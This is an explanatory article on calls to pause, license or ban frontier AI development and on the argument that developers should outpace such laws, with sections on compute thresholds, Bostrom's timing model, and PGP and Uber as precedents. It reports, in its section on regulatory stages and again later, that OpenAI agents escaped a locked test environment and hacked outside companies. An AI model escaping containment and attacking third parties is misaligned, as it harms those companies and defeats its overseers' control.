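# Calls to ban or restrict AI development, and the argument that innovation should outpace them

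## What is being proposed and the terms of the debate

Calls to ban or restrict AI development are proposals to slow, pause, license or prohibit work on the most capable AI systems. They first drew wide attention in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked developers to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. US senators, state legislators and the heads of leading AI companies have since made their own proposals, several of them much stricter.

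Proponents of outpacing argue that the best response to proposed restrictions is to develop and deploy AI so quickly that the restrictions arrive too late to matter. They reason that law is slow and that a technology many people already use is hard to ban. Whether this works depends partly on what a restriction would stop and at what stage of an AI model's life it would apply.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

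A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train one by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of simple mathematical operations, while a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its predictions. These numbers, called weights or parameters, store what the model has learned. Pre-training, the first phase, gives the model general knowledge and skills. Post-training then shapes it to follow instructions, work through problems step by step and decline some requests.

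Deployment means putting the trained model to use. In a draft statute, Dean W. Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, distinguishes the main forms of deployment. In hosted inference, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. In an open-weights release, anyone can download the weights. A developer can switch off a hosted model at any time but cannot recall an open-weight model, because copies are on machines it does not control.

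A rule can apply before training, by limiting the chips and data centres that training needs. It can apply to training itself, for instance by forbidding runs above a certain size. It can also apply at release or afterwards, for instance when a government orders a company to withdraw a model.

It matters which stage of AI development a law regulates. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A law requiring approval only before release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was still testing the system internally, but a rule about training or testing might have.

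The 2023 letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Newer bills often cover both development and deployment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, would provide for federal oversight of "development and deployment". The distinction between the two also affects preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, whose three-year preemption clause applies only to state laws that specifically regulate model development.

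Laws that regulate training must define which models they cover, and they commonly do so by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is usually measured by counting arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act places requirements on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class that includes those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). A former US rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

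*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) supports measuring compute because lawmakers have to identify the most dangerous models, and more compute tends to mean more capability. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and a developer that cuts it to escape a rule will probably end up with a weaker model.

The compute threshold can determine whether a model is regulated or forbidden. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* adds that runs above 10²² operations would need declaration, approval and oversight.

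Compute has weaknesses as a legal yardstick. A fixed threshold does not rise as the leading models advance. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have crossed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and many of those will by then be well behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that post-training for reasoning can improve a model a great deal with relatively little compute. For o1-high, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A future model could therefore stay far below a threshold and still outperform the models it was meant to catch. MIRI's plan has a separate limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, which would narrow this gap. The limit would not help if developers found ways to improve models without extra training compute, a possibility MIRI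 itself discusses.

### The proposals, from weakest to strongest

A pause temporarily halts some kind of AI development, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A ban prohibits it with no end date, or until a very demanding condition is met. American bills often use "moratorium" to mean a pause, but the word also refers to the attempt to stop US states from regulating AI.

Coordinated slowing is the mildest proposal. "Pacing the Frontier" is a statement that 1,224 employees of AI companies had signed when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, but does not call for anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes the tools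 as something to use if slowing ever becomes necessary.

A fixed pause would stop some AI development. The 2023 letter called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal regulator has established safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The pause has no fixed end date, so it would last five years if the regulator took that long to establish the rules.

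Under a licensing system, the government decides whether each AI model may be released. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up such a system for advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

Other proposals limit the hardware. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product approval, jobs, electricity prices and several other matters. It would also ban the export of chips for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to countries without comparable laws.

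The strictest proposal is a permanent ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work, but the Act's definition also includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also calls for a prohibition, but one that could be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support.

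This order is approximate. A six-month pause expires by itself, but a strict regulator could use a licensing law to keep a model off the market indefinitely. The data centre bill would stop new building but leave companies free to train models in the centres they already have. Slowing AI does not always require a law. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists options such as persuading funders and chipmakers to stop advancing the technology, and moving researchers from risky projects to other work.

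### Who supports restrictions, and who opposes them

Many supporters of a ban or restrictions fear that people will lose control of AI. "Pacing the Frontier," a statement from AI company employees, warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. In a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that coordinating the pace of AI development is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

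Misuse is a separate worry, because a model that does exactly what its user wants can still help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The danger is harder to manage with open-weight models, since the developer cannot cut off a dangerous user. Not everyone who shares this concern wants a ban. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned of the risk of such attacks in the summer of 2026 but said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026).

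Other supporters are mainly concerned about jobs and local costs. The data centre bill cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The bill would also require that new data centres not raise consumers' electricity bills, and that affected communities be able to reject the centres. Unions such as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA are prominent among the endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. Other endorsers include Christian organisations, parents' groups and the campaign group Pause AI.

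The coalition crosses party lines. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, both oppose data centres. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, as saying that "we must slow down development". The coalition's members agree that AI should slow down, but not on how to slow it. Some towns object to noisy data centres, which a limit on training runs would do little to address. People who fear extinction would not be reassured by a promise of union construction jobs.

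President Trump is the most powerful opponent of restrictions. Basu sums up his approach as "build faster, regulate less, beat China". The argument about China is that a country that slows down alone gives the lead to its rivals. Grace recorded a version of this argument in 2022, that pressure from safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, and reckless developers would build advanced AI first. This is a serious objection to a purely national pause. It is weaker against restrictions that also bind rivals, and each of Sanders's bills includes export controls for that reason or seeks international agreements. It is unclear whether China and others would agree to such restrictions, and whether anyone could check that they complied.

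Another objection concerns the concentration of power. Basu reports that some of Trump's allies in venture capital regard the safety warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to lock in favourable regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has told the worried companies to slow themselves down and leave their competitors alone. His advice does not address the companies' stated concern that a firm slowing down alone loses ground to rivals building the same systems. Other critics fear governments more than companies, and thezvi observed that some of them see "international tyranny" in even the preparations for an agreement.

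A delay would also postpone or lose benefits, above all in medicine. Grace argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies, and gave the example of US regulators, who banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If that account is right, societies can restrain even a valuable technology, but doing so can lead to a great many deaths.

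### Lead time and the record of each case

Lead time is the time between the first prominent call for a restriction and the day the restriction becomes legally binding. Anyone who hopes to outpace the restriction has that long to act.

Sanders and Casar unveiled their superintelligence bill on 23 September 2026, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The Statement on Superintelligence had called for a prohibition the year before, so the lead time starts with the statement at the latest. It ends when a restriction becomes binding, and has no end date if that never happens. A legislature may pass a law well before its duties apply, and a company's voluntary promise is not legally binding.

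Each of the eight cases closes with a record of four items:

1. when someone first called for the restriction;
2. when, if ever, it became binding;
3. what developers built or released in between;
4. whether that changed the outcome.

The last item takes the most judgement, because a bill can fail through a veto or a lost vote that may have had little to do with the speed of AI development. It also matters whether a law covers what already exists. The 2023 pause would not have applied to systems on the market, so a developer that finished training before the pause began would have escaped it. The data centre bill, by contrast, would stop construction already under way, and the superintelligence bill would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Finishing early would therefore protect a developer much less under these bills than under a rule that applies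 only to new work.

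## The argument that AI should advance faster than the restrictions

People who make the outpacing argument predict that laws restricting AI will arrive late, and that by then so many people will depend on AI that a ban would be unworkable. They also think society is better off this way. A person can accept any of these claims without the others. For example, someone might expect legislators to be too slow and regret it, or welcome fast development but doubt that it will prevent any law. Few of the writers associated with the argument make all three claims, and some were not writing about advanced AI.

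### Who has argued what

The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2020) comes closest to making the whole argument. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, he defends innovators who release products without waiting for official approval, even when they bend or break existing rules. They practice permissionless innovation, which as a policy means letting people release new technology freely and dealing with harms afterwards. Thierer argues that governments increasingly cannot keep up with such products, and that officials find it very hard to take away products people have come to rely on. He also thinks society should tolerate a good deal of evasion because it spreads useful inventions and puts pressure on outdated laws.

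Thierer's examples include private drones, 3D printers and cryptocurrencies. The book came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so anyone who applies its argument to frontier models has to justify doing so separately. He also concedes that governments sometimes crack down quickly and occasionally succeed, and that some technologies are risky enough to need a more sophisticated approach.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, argues for speed on the basis of AI's benefits. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that big AI companies should be free to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and that the greatest risk is China winning global dominance in AI. Fortune (2023) reported his condition that the companies not achieve regulatory capture, in which wealthy firms design rules that only they can meet. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist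 Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) endorsed "accelerationism", the deliberate speeding up of technological development. He added that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". If he is right, speed would be justified even where legislators act quickly.

Daniel Jeffries's essay "Let's Speed Up AI" appeared in early 2023, shortly before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. According to *An Interesting View of AI Deployment* (Arnold, 2023), Jeffries expects wide and rapid use of AI to produce both the applications and the controls that society needs. He ridiculed the idea that people can imagine every problem in advance. His claim is about how a technology becomes safe, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what legislators do.

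Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose online movement that formed around 2022. Its adherents consider technological growth good, and often nearly inevitable, and want to speed it up. Most would welcome the defeat of AI restrictions, but wanting faster growth is not the same as predicting when laws will take effect.

In 2026, David Sacks advised worried companies to slow themselves down. His advice is about who should bear the burden of caution, so a person could agree with him and still expect Congress to pass a strict law next year.

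### The premises

To conclude that developers should speed up in order to defeat restrictions, a person has to accept four premises:

1. Restrictions take a long time to become binding.
2. Entrenchment comes first. Entrenchment is the point at which so many people or firms depend on a technology that banning it becomes politically or practically too costly.
3. Developing AI faster does not itself bring the restrictions sooner.
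4. The restrictions would do more harm than the speed.

The last premise is a moral one. A company could advance its technology before the law can restrict it and still leave the world worse off, so evidence that outpacing the law works does not show that anyone should try it.

### The pacing problem

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. In Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), Tekla Emborg credits the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who described it in 2011. She illustrates it by noting that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years and ChatGPT two months. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act addressed systems built for particular purposes and did not define general-purpose AI, so legislators had to add rules for models like GPT-4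 during the negotiations.

Agencies can be slow even after a legislature has given them power to act. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson describes the "ossification" of American rulemaking, which now involves so much procedure and legal risk that agencies often avoid updating their rules. Instead, they use guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are quicker but less open to public scrutiny.

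Writers who agree about the pacing problem disagree about what to do, and the problem supports a pause in AI development about as well as it supports faster development. Thierer prefers "soft law", such as industry standards, agency workshops and codes of conduct, because officials can revise it quickly. Emborg points out that governments could either speed up oversight or slow down the technology. She concentrates on faster oversight, for instance by letting the Commission amend parts of the AI Act without the full legislative procedure, but she also urges policymakers to consider an emergency brake on highly capable AI.

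Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that policymakers are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. If they are right, developers cannot count on having years before restrictions arrive. A hasty statute also tends to survive because companies reorganise their business around it, and one passed in a large market can spread well beyond its borders. California's flammability rule for furniture, for example, became in effect a national standard, and the flame retardants it encouraged may be toxic.

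Supporters of this argument would prefer legislators to do little, and to add two kinds of clause when they must act. A sunrise clause delays a law until some condition is met, such as an agency having the expertise to enforce it, which gives developers more time. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless legislators renew it, so a company that failed to advance faster than a restriction might still be able to wait for it to end.

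A company can also be sued over its AI before any AI statute exists. Dickinson and Frazier note that courts can already apply the law of negligence, defective products and defamation to AI. Such lawsuits are slow and usually end in compensation rather than a prohibition, but a developer cannot avoid them by releasing its product early.

### Entrenchment and the Collingridge dilemma

According to Thierer, new devices and services become entrenched because people quickly build them into their lives, take them for granted and resist losing them. Politicians who try to remove a popular product face angry voters as well as the company. The usual example is Uber, the ride-hailing firm, which tried to become "too big to ban".

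David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily control a technology when it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. For example, a city could have easily restricted cars in 1900, when few people could have predicted the pollution and congestion, but cannot easily do so once its suburbs depend on them.

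The Collingridge dilemma explains why a developer might want to get through the early period quickly. It also gives supporters of restrictions a reason to act before the evidence is complete, because control may be impractical by the time they have proof. Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep their options open and to favour technologies whose mistakes they could correct. Outpacing restrictions has the opposite aim. A company that releases an open-weight model to make a ban pointless also makes the model impossible to withdraw if it proves dangerous.

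How soon AI becomes entrenched depends on what counts as dependence. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products across the economy. They expect adoption to take decades in many fields, because organisations have to change how they work and safety-critical industries are rightly cautious. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around electric motors, which took a generation or more. AI has become far more capable since the essay appeared, but that alone does not refute its claim about how quickly organisations change.

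On this view, user numbers are a poor measure of how entrenched AI is. ChatGPT's first 100 million users could have gone back to search engines with little trouble, but a hospital that had rebuilt its scheduling and records around an AI system would find a ban much harder to adjust to. If that kind of dependence takes ten years to develop, even a slow legislature has time to act first. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless oppose drastic restrictions, and they think slow adoption gives society time to adapt.

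The record of other technologies is mixed. The American Institute for Economic Research noted in a sympathetic review of Thierer's book that US aviation regulators obstructed drones so much that some innovators moved their work to Britain and Canada. The Food and Drug Administration also kept strict control of medical devices. The music-sharing service Napster shut down over copyright infringement, but it prepared the way for the licensed streaming services that now dominate the industry.

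In aviation and medicine, a regulator already had the power to approve or refuse new products when the innovators arrived. Such a regulator is harder to outpace than a legislature starting from nothing, and several of the bills now before Congress would create one for frontier models. Napster's popularity did not save the company, but the habit it had encouraged, getting music online, survived in a form that copyright owners could accept.

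### Existing products and future models

Even a fully entrenched product may not protect what its developer plans to build next. If a billion people used a company's current model every day and no government dared switch it off, a legislature could still forbid training anything more powerful. Users would keep the service they depend on, so they would have much less reason to protest than if they lost it. The pause that the 2023 open letter requested would have worked this way.

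Most of the people who would lose immediately from a cap on AI training are developers, investors and chipmakers. They have money and influence, but chatbot users far outnumber them, so a cap is easier to defend politically than a ban on chatbots. It is also the restriction that matters most to people who fear superintelligence.

Present use of AI could protect future training in some ways. Thierer observes that people who have grown used to a technology also expect better versions, so voters might resent a freeze. Companies use the revenue from existing products to pay for new models and for lobbying. Some restrictions would also affect current services as well as future training. A limit on chips or data centres could make those services slower or more expensive, and a total ban on training would stop developers from updating the models already in use. A law that capped only the largest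 training runs would avoid most of these effects.

Open-weight release gives more lasting protection to the model itself, but it does not supply the computing power for a successor.

### Whether speed brings restrictions sooner

Dickinson describes a cycle that has followed new technologies since the printing press: people marvel at them, then fear them, then legislate. He uses it to argue against legislation, but it is also a warning to anyone who hopes to avoid laws by moving fast. If fear leads to legislation, a faster and more conspicuous rollout could bring on both sooner. The risk is greatest if developers save time by cutting back on testing, since a serious accident can persuade a government to act in weeks.

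An illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Suppose each month has a chance *h* of an incident serious enough to trigger emergency restrictions, and AI needs *T* months to become entrenched. If the months are independent, the chance that AI becomes entrenched before any such incident is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Monthly chance of an incident (*h*) | Months to entrenchment (*T*) | Chance that entrenchment comes first |
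|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 79% |
| 1% | 18 | 83% |
| 1.33% | 18 | 79% |
| 2% | 18 | 70% |

If the monthly risk is 1% and the work will take two more years, the developers have about a 79% chance of finishing in time. Finishing six months sooner raises the chance to 83% if the monthly risk stays the same. If the faster pace doubles the monthly risk to 2%, the chance falls to about 70%, which is worse than on the original schedule. Cutting the time by a quarter helps only if it raises the monthly risk by less than about a third, which here means keeping it below about 1.33%.

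The model leaves out ordinary legislation, and including it would strengthen the case for speed. If a ban were fixed to take effect in month 20, developers who needed 24 months would certainly fail, while those who needed 18 would still have their 70% chance. Racing therefore makes most sense against a law with a known and distant start date, and least sense against emergency action after an accident. The model also assumes that entrenchment always prevents a ban. If it worked only half the time, every figure in the last column should be halved.

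Nobody knows how much AI incidents hasten restrictions. OpenAI revealed its agents' escape two months before Sanders and Casar unveiled their superintelligence bill. That timing is consistent with incidents hastening restrictions, but calls for a ban on superintelligence were already a year old. Accidents also explain only part of what happened to nuclear power, which people often cite as a technology that accidents stopped. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors because of cost before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

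Campaigns for restrictions can also backfire. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists several ways this could happen. If campaigners fail to get a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. The campaign might also draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition between them, or lead AI companies to band together and play down the risks. Bostrom also mentions compute overhang, in which computing power or know-how builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards.

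A reckless company may therefore help those who want a ban, just as an unpopular or badly designed pause may help those who oppose one. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire "many and quite plausible", but he does not estimate how likely they are.

### What bad or early law would cost

Critics of restrictions argue that they do more harm than rapid development, partly because laws made in a hurry are flawed. Dickinson argues that early rules fix technology in its first designs, discourage experiments, and tend to favour large companies, which can afford to comply and can influence the drafting. He cites Mississippi's law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and its rival Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply.

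These are good reasons to be wary of detailed rules for AI products, but weaker reasons to oppose a cap on very large training runs, which at first would affect only a few rich companies. Dickinson and Frazier reply that such caps apply more broadly over time, as more models cross the threshold.

Permissionless innovation depends on being able to remedy harm after it happens. When a gadget is faulty or a chatbot libels someone, a court can order compensation and the manufacturer can fix the fault. The approach is much less suited to disasters, because the victims may be dead and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. Dickinson and Frazier would allow temporary, narrow statutes where AI poses new risks to society as a whole.

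### The cost of delay and Bostrom's timing model

The ethical case for speed is that people are dying now of diseases that advanced AI might cure. Bostrom estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His analysis takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which means that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. The simplest version compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

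(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If life expectancy rose only from 40 years to 60, the same reasoning would give a limit of 33%.

The second version asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch today, and let this chance shrink at a continuous rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the annual risk of death before launch and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The delay that gives people the most expected years of life is

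*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay at all if that comes out negative. The formula gives these delays for some sample values:

| Initial risk of catastrophe | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

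Bostrom argues that the best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting is pointless if the research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it moves very fast. He adds that the best delay becomes longer if people care less about years far in the future, or value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. It generally becomes shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor also favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

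Bostrom's model assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is what an average of 40 remaining years implies if age makes no difference. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The model therefore counts about three times as many deaths during a short delay as would really occur. If the formula uses the lower rate, the best delay lengthens from eight months to roughly a decade, for an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year.

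Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners, but once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects very rapid progress on safety for weeks or months after AGI arrives, and fast progress for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best course, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

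Bostrom's models only partly support the outpacing argument. They often favour fast development, but he would slow down at deployment, and companies entrench their products by deploying them. A developer that made its AI impossible to ban would also make it harder to hold back for testing. Bostrom also considers a version in which developers test the system repeatedly, launching soon if it passes and waiting if it fails. These tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

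The kind of pause he finds relatively attractive does not require a law. A company ahead of its competitors could use its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause would end when a rival caught up. He adds that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. That may be too short for the safety work he has in mind.

Bostrom writes that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself imply any particular policy. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, he replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct.

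### Replies to the case for speed

Andreessen's charge of murder assumes that slowing AI development also delays its medical benefits. Some restrictions would do that, but a cap on new training runs would leave doctors and scientists free to use the models they already have. New drugs must also go through clinical trials, as Bostrom points out, so even a large advance in AI would take time to reduce death rates. An effective treatment for ageing that did not depend on AGI would greatly weaken the case for haste. Bostrom says if people became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI.

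The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom has left out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight to the enormous number of people who could live if humanity survives. On that view, a small risk of extinction can outweigh a large benefit to people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges the limitation and leaves the wider analysis for later. Haggstrom answers that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, particularly when policymakers may read it. One possible reply, made in a comment in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that governments usually count even fewer people than Bostrom does, since they care relatively little about foreigners.

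Counting future people does not necessarily favour waiting indefinitely, because humanity could destroy itself by other means in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed the danger of launching AGI against these background risks and found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, far below the 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. Binder also found that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should, which is a reason not to leave the timing to the companies.

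Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom has described what people want. He suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and Bostrom does allow for some aversion to risk. But a model that measures success mainly in years of life will miss much of what people care about, including their children and the survival of their communities.

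Last, Haggstrom argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a prohibition. Supporters of speed can respond that people who are dying now have not consented to a delay either. This argument is harder to answer for those who want to outpace the law, because they aim to finish before voters and their representatives can decide.

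## Encryption software and Uber: earlier products released before the law could stop them

Phil Zimmermann and the ride-hailing company Uber both got their products into use before American law could stop them, but in different ways. In 1991 Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, gave away an encryption program because he feared the government would soon forbid it. Once people had copied the program, nobody could take it back. Uber put so many cars on the road and won so many regular passengers that city politicians were afraid to restrict it, though those in New York lost that fear within three years.

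### PGP and the Senate bill

Encryption scrambles a message so that only a person with the right key can read it. Zimmermann's program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used public-key cryptography, which gives each user two linked keys, one to publish and one to keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the secret key can decrypt it, so two people who have never met can write privately without first agreeing on a password. The secret keys stayed on the users' computers, so the police could not get them from a telephone company.

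Senator Joseph Biden introduced S.266, a counter-terrorism bill, on 24 January 1991, according to *BIDEN, JOSEPH R., JR. (a Senator from Delaware)*, GovInfo's index to the Congressional Record. The section that alarmed Zimmermann expressed the "sense of Congress" that communications companies and equipment makers should ensure that their systems "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of messages when the law authorised it. The section appears in *Senate Bill 266* (1991), a page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

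A sense-of-Congress resolution states an opinion and binds nobody. According to the official description, the section would not have amended the wiretap laws or given the police new powers. Zimmermann called the resolution non-binding in a 1996 court declaration that EFF published, but he was worried about the law that might come next. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalls in Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private*. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) describes working without funding "in a race against time" to publish PGP before such software became illegal.

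Zimmermann sent the first version of PGP to two friends on 5 June 1991, as he recounts in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). One posted it to Peacenet, an internet service used by political activists all over the world. The other uploaded it to many electronic bulletin boards and to a discussion group on Usenet, an early internet forum. This second friend marked the Usenet copy "US only" at Zimmermann's request, but the label had no practical effect, and PGP soon spread abroad.

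The Senate resolution failed shortly afterwards. Zimmermann credits an outcry from civil liberties groups, so PGP probably had little to do with it. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to make their networks easier to tap, but it did not require them to decrypt messages that customers had encrypted themselves.

### The investigation and the export rules

PGP did conflict with an existing law. The State Department's Munitions List covered items, mostly weapons, that nobody could export without a licence, and it included encryption software. Licences were hard to get for software that the government could not easily break. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether PGP's spread overseas was an illegal export. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself.

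The investigation put Zimmermann and his helpers at risk but did not slow PGP's development. Volunteers abroad and in the United States kept improving the program, and in September 1992 they released a second version in ten foreign languages. The 1995 book did not name Hal Finney, an American who worked on that version, because Zimmermann thought it unsafe to identify anyone within reach of US prosecutors. Zimmermann also suspected that the case had made PGP more popular by giving it a "forbidden" flavour.

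Private pressure also failed to stop the spread of PGP. Jim Bidzos, who licensed the patents on its encryption method, had refused Zimmermann a free licence. He pressed CompuServe, America Online and several universities to remove PGP from their computers, but by then the software was "impossible to contain", according to the magazine article *Cypher Wars*.

Zimmermann then exploited a weakness in the export rules by publishing PGP's entire source code as a printed book, which a reader abroad could scan into a computer. He applied for permission to export the book, reasoning that the government would find it politically difficult to refuse when anyone could find it in a library. The State Department had already cleared another book containing encryption code.

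On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason. William Keane, who had overseen it, warned that the decision changed nothing in law. "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export," he said in a newspaper interview quoted in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (1996), a post to a cryptography mailing list.

At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration eased the rules by moving commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control. In January 2000 the department let companies export most retail encryption products, of any strength, after a technical review. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, calls this period "a decade of struggle". Software companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and civil liberties lawyers challenged the controls in court. PGP probably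 helped their case, since it was hard to defend controls on a kind of software that people were already using around the world.

Congress was not about to ban encryption software in 1991, so PGP's release achieved less than the legend suggests. The release did protect the program against any later ban. Such a law could have made PGP's users criminals and scared businesses away from it, but it could not have deleted the copies people already had.

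### Uber and regulatory entrepreneurship

Uber had no such protection. Its service ran through an app that the company controlled, and its drivers worked on public streets, where a city could fine them and seize their cars, so it needed the authorities to tolerate it. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, the law professors Barry and Pollman (2016) call a company a regulatory entrepreneur if it enters a business knowing that it will need to get the law changed and planning to do so. The idea overlaps with Thierer's evasive entrepreneurship, but Barry and Pollman pay more attention to the politics.

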